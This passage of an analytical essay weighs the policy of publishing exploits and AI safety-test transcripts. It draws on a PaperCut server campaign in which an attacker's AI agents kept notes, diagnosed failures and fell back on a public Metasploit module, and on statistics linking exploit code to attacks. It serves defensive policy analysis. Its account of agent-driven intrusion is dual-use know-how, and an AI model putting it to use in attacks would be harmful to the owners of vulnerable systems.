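The attacker's own exploit often failed on real servers. The project's notes from 1 September list 291 failed targets by cause, and in 161 of them the attack had run but returned no result. The attacker then added the published exploit, a Metasploit module, as an alternative for cases where the original was unreliable. The module also failed on a large scale at first because of a configuration mistake, but after the agents corrected it, it produced at least one more complete break-in.

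It is unknown how many servers were protected or compromised because of the module. GreyNoise counted more than 223 compromised servers by the end of 1 September and the rest on 2 September, but neither company separates the break-ins that used the public code. Hunt.io's *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* (2026) reports evidence in the same files that the attacker had also tested a second way into PaperCut servers that had weak access settings.

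For this attacker, a ready-made exploit on the first day would have saved less than four hours. Keeping the Metasploit module private could have mattered more, because it would have removed a fallback from a campaign already running. A published exploit can make an existing attack more reliable even if the attacker did not need it to start, which is a different harm from the one researchers usually worry about.

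### What the attacker's notes show about transcripts

The recovered files are also relevant to the argument about transcripts. The agents kept timestamped notes of what they had tried, what had failed, how they had changed the code and what to do next. A summary file carried the important points from one session to the next, so a new session did not have to repeat the research.

A published transcript from a safety test contains much of the same information, and someone else's agent could use it in the same way. Before this campaign, the claim that transcripts help attackers rested mostly on reasoning. Blackpoint's account is practical evidence that agents work faster when they have a record of earlier attempts, including failed ones. It also suggests that deleting the final exploit from a transcript before publishing it would remove only part of the danger.

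The attacker's notes also helped defenders, because Blackpoint used them to describe the campaign's weak points and list signs of a break-in. Hunt.io gave the victim data to the affected countries' national computer security teams before publishing its findings. Researchers who find a dangerous exploit in a transcript could likewise share it with defenders before they publish.

### How long servers stay open

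The harm from a published exploit also depends on how long users take to install the patch. *Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch* (Paganini, 2026) reported that 47% of the PaperCut installations in one count were still running vulnerable versions on 30 August, three days after the advisory. The figure does not show how long those installations stayed vulnerable.

Installing a patch promptly was not enough. watchTowr found a way around the first emergency patch on the day it came out. On 1 September, Rapid7 warned that the second was also incomplete and that everyone needed a third. Fully tested versions were available by 10 September, when PaperCut last updated its *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026). Any waiting period for these flaws should therefore start no earlier than the third patch.

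Patching took longer for some users of Gitea, a program that organisations use to host their own code. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reports that 8,393 Gitea servers were still open to a serious flaw on 27 August, 31 days after the fix. Public exploit code existed, and attackers were reportedly using unpatched servers to mine cryptocurrency. This count cannot be compared directly with the 47% share for PaperCut, but it shows that thousands of owners can miss a fix for a month while attacks are under way.

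Some owners leave fixes uninstalled for years. GreyNoise found that the PaperCut attacker took over certain networks through two Windows flaws with CVE numbers from 2021 that the victims had never patched. The attacker's collection of public tools also contained two proofs of concept for a flaw from 2023, though GreyNoise did not see every tool in use. No practical waiting period would protect networks like these. A 90-day wait would have covered the worst of the PaperCut attacks, which took place within days of the advisory. It would also have covered most owners who install updates within a few months.

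These delays come after the vendor has produced a patch. For zero-days, the time the vendor takes to produce one adds to the delay. A 2026 study by Jibunoh and colleagues found that zero-days stay unpatched for a median of 9 days after someone detects an attack, and for 34 days on average. The average is much higher because a minority take far longer than the rest.

### Exploit code and attacks across 100,000 flaws

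One campaign is not enough to tell how often published exploits lead to attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides broader evidence. It compares 13 American firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, with two groups of firms outside the programme: Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and 26 large companies from elsewhere.

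Mosk checked each flaw against CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues of known attacks and four collections of published exploits. The table covers flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 and counts attacks and exploit code up to 28 October 2026.

| Firms whose products had the flaw | Flaws | Public exploit code | Known attacks | Share of attacked flaws already under attack at publication |
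|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 9,246 | 4.61% | 2.39% | 57% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | 5,287 | 2.53% | 1.42% | 44% |
| Chinese firms | 3,906 | 2.25% | 1.61% | 25% |
| All others | 84,790 | 4.75% | 1.49% | 41% |

Mosk describes exploit code and attacks as "only loosely linked", because much of the public code is never used in attacks and attackers often use unpublished code. The table supports the first point. Across all four groups, about 4.5% of flaws had public exploit code and about 1.6% had a known attack. Even if every attacked flaw also had public code, roughly 65% of the flaws with code would have had no known attack.

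About 43% of the attacked flaws were already under attack when they became public, so an exploit published later could not have caused the first attacks on them. It could still have brought in more attackers, as the PaperCut case shows. The catalogues mostly record whether attackers have used a flaw, not how many victims there were, so a flaw that one spy agency used once counts the same as a flaw behind thousands of break-ins.

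The catalogues also miss some attacks and list others late. The median delay between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack was zero days for Glasswing firms and 175 days for Chinese firms. The attacked flaws in the Chinese firms' products were mostly in routers and cameras. Some flaws may seem unused only because few security companies watch the products they are in.

### More exploit code without more known attacks

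The launch of Glasswing was also close to an experiment, because the firms in the programme suddenly published many more flaws and outsiders wrote exploits for some of them. Compared with the 26 large firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of flaws. But the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

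If public exploit code regularly led to new attacks, attacks should have increased too. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the highest expected return, so they don't necessarily attack more when more exploits become available. On this view, publishing an exploit may mainly redirect attackers from one product to another, which still harms the second product's owners but adds less to total harm.

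The result is weaker than it first appears. The comparison with the 26 firms includes only two months of flaws published after the April launch, because many more organisations joined Glasswing in June. Mosk notes that the numbers rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. The extra flaws also came largely from a model searching code, and attackers may have had little interest in them whether or not an exploit existed.

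Mosk tried to check this last possibility with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public service that estimates each flaw's chance of being attacked in the next 30 days. The additional flaws looked about as dangerous as earlier ones. But early scores depend heavily on a flaw's general features and can be badly wrong. According to SOCRadar, one of the two PaperCut flaws had a score of 1% around the time the agents finished breaking into 440 servers.

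The limited-capacity explanation may also become outdated. In the PaperCut campaign, agents did the work that usually limits an attacker, such as sorting targets, diagnosing failed attempts and correcting the code. The attacker's software could handle 200 targets at once and retry failures up to 100 times. If many attackers gain this capacity, they will have less reason to ignore a published exploit for a minor product. Mosk's data run to October 2026, but the comparison most relevant to exploit code covers only flaws published up to May, before this campaign.

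### Why attacks and exploits rise together

Comparing attack rates for flaws with and without public exploit code would be simpler, but it would not show whether the code caused the attacks. The flaws with code would almost certainly be attacked more, but this could happen even if the code had no effect, because flaws in popular products that give an attacker full control attract both researchers who write exploits and criminals.

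An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 2,000 flaws, of which 100 are attractive to attackers. Attackers use 20% of the attractive flaws and 1% of the others, whether or not exploit code has been published. Researchers publish exploits for 50 of the attractive flaws and 100 of the others.

| | Attractive flaws | Other flaws | Attacked | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
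| With public code | 50 | 100 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 7.3% |
| Without public code | 50 | 1,800 | 10 + 18 = 28 | 1.5% |

The attack rate is almost five times as high for flaws with public code, although the code has no effect. Comparing flaws that are attractive to attackers only with each other would remove the difference, but researchers cannot measure attractiveness precisely. Severity scores capture part of it, but not how many servers are exposed or how much money the owners might pay.

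Comparing attacks before and after an exploit's release has a different problem, because much else happens at the same time. For PaperCut, the advisory, the patches, the technical write-ups and the Metasploit module all appeared within five days. watchTowr saw its first real attack on 30 August and had seen over 1,000 attempts by the time it published its account. Dating the module to 31 August and counting attacks before and after it would show a steep rise, but attacks were already increasing. Sometimes researchers write an exploit because attackers are already using the flaw.

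Earlier studies do not separate these causes either. Mosk cites 2006 work by Arora and colleagues that found that both disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch increase attacks in the short run. Bilge and Dumitras reported in 2012 that attacks can grow by several orders of magnitude after disclosure, and Mitra and Ransbotham found in 2015 that disclosure leads to earlier attacks. All three results concern the release of information about a flaw. They give good reason to expect some harm from publishing an exploit, but they do not measure how much harm an exploit adds once the patch and advisory are public.

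A better study would use exploits whose release dates don't depend on how attractive the flaws are to attackers. Project Zero's decision to drop its fixed 30-day wait may let researchers do this by comparing attacks on similar flaws under the old and new policies. But criminals later use so few of the flaws Project Zero publishes that the result would be imprecise. Project Zero also rarely releases exploits that are ready for an attack.

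### What withholding does to different attackers

Withholding an exploit has no effect on people who already have one, including whoever attacked PaperCut on 26 August and anyone else who finds or buys zero-days. Publishing it could hurt them slightly by helping defenders recognise the attack.

Withholding exploits delays a skilled attacker who has a capable agent. The delay would have been a few hours in the PaperCut campaign, and would be longer for harder targets such as browsers, where GLM-5.3's fastest successful attempt took about 12 hours. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, finds that AI greatly increases what sophisticated attackers can do. These attackers benefit least from published exploits, though they can use them as a fallback.

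Some attackers, however, use agents that search for published exploits and run them. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one attacker whose agent, also running on a DeepSeek model, looked for weaknesses, downloaded public exploit code and tried it on the targets. Without that code, the attacker would have failed against a particular product or had to wait until someone else published an exploit. The attacker could also have switched to another product, because the agent was choosing from everything available online.

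Withholding a working exploit probably hinders attackers with little skill the most. Cisco Talos reports that they get poor results from AI and struggle to improve what they build. A published exploit would spare them from writing one, the step they are least able to complete. They would still have to find targets and use the access they gain, and no study has counted how many of them have been stopped because an exploit was withheld.

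| Attacker | Effect of withholding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Already has an exploit | None | Strong |
| Skilled, with a capable agent | Delays by hours or days; may reduce the number of victims | One well-documented campaign |
| Relies on an agent that collects public exploits | Prevents attacks on that flaw until another exploit appears; may redirect them | One case, with little known about its success |
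| Unskilled, without a capable agent | Often prevents | Mostly indirect |

The last two rows apply only while nobody else has published an exploit. For PaperCut, a ninth repository would have changed little. But PaperCut was unusual, since more than 95% of the flaws in Mosk's data had no known public exploit. When an agent builds an exploit for a less prominent flaw, as in 10 of the 17 successes in the Android study, releasing it may give the first working copy to people who could not have made one. Researchers can check for existing exploits on the day they plan to publish. Defenders do not always need a public copy. Horizon3, for example, built the PaperCut attack into a test that customers could run safely on their own servers, and released it on the day the agents started work.
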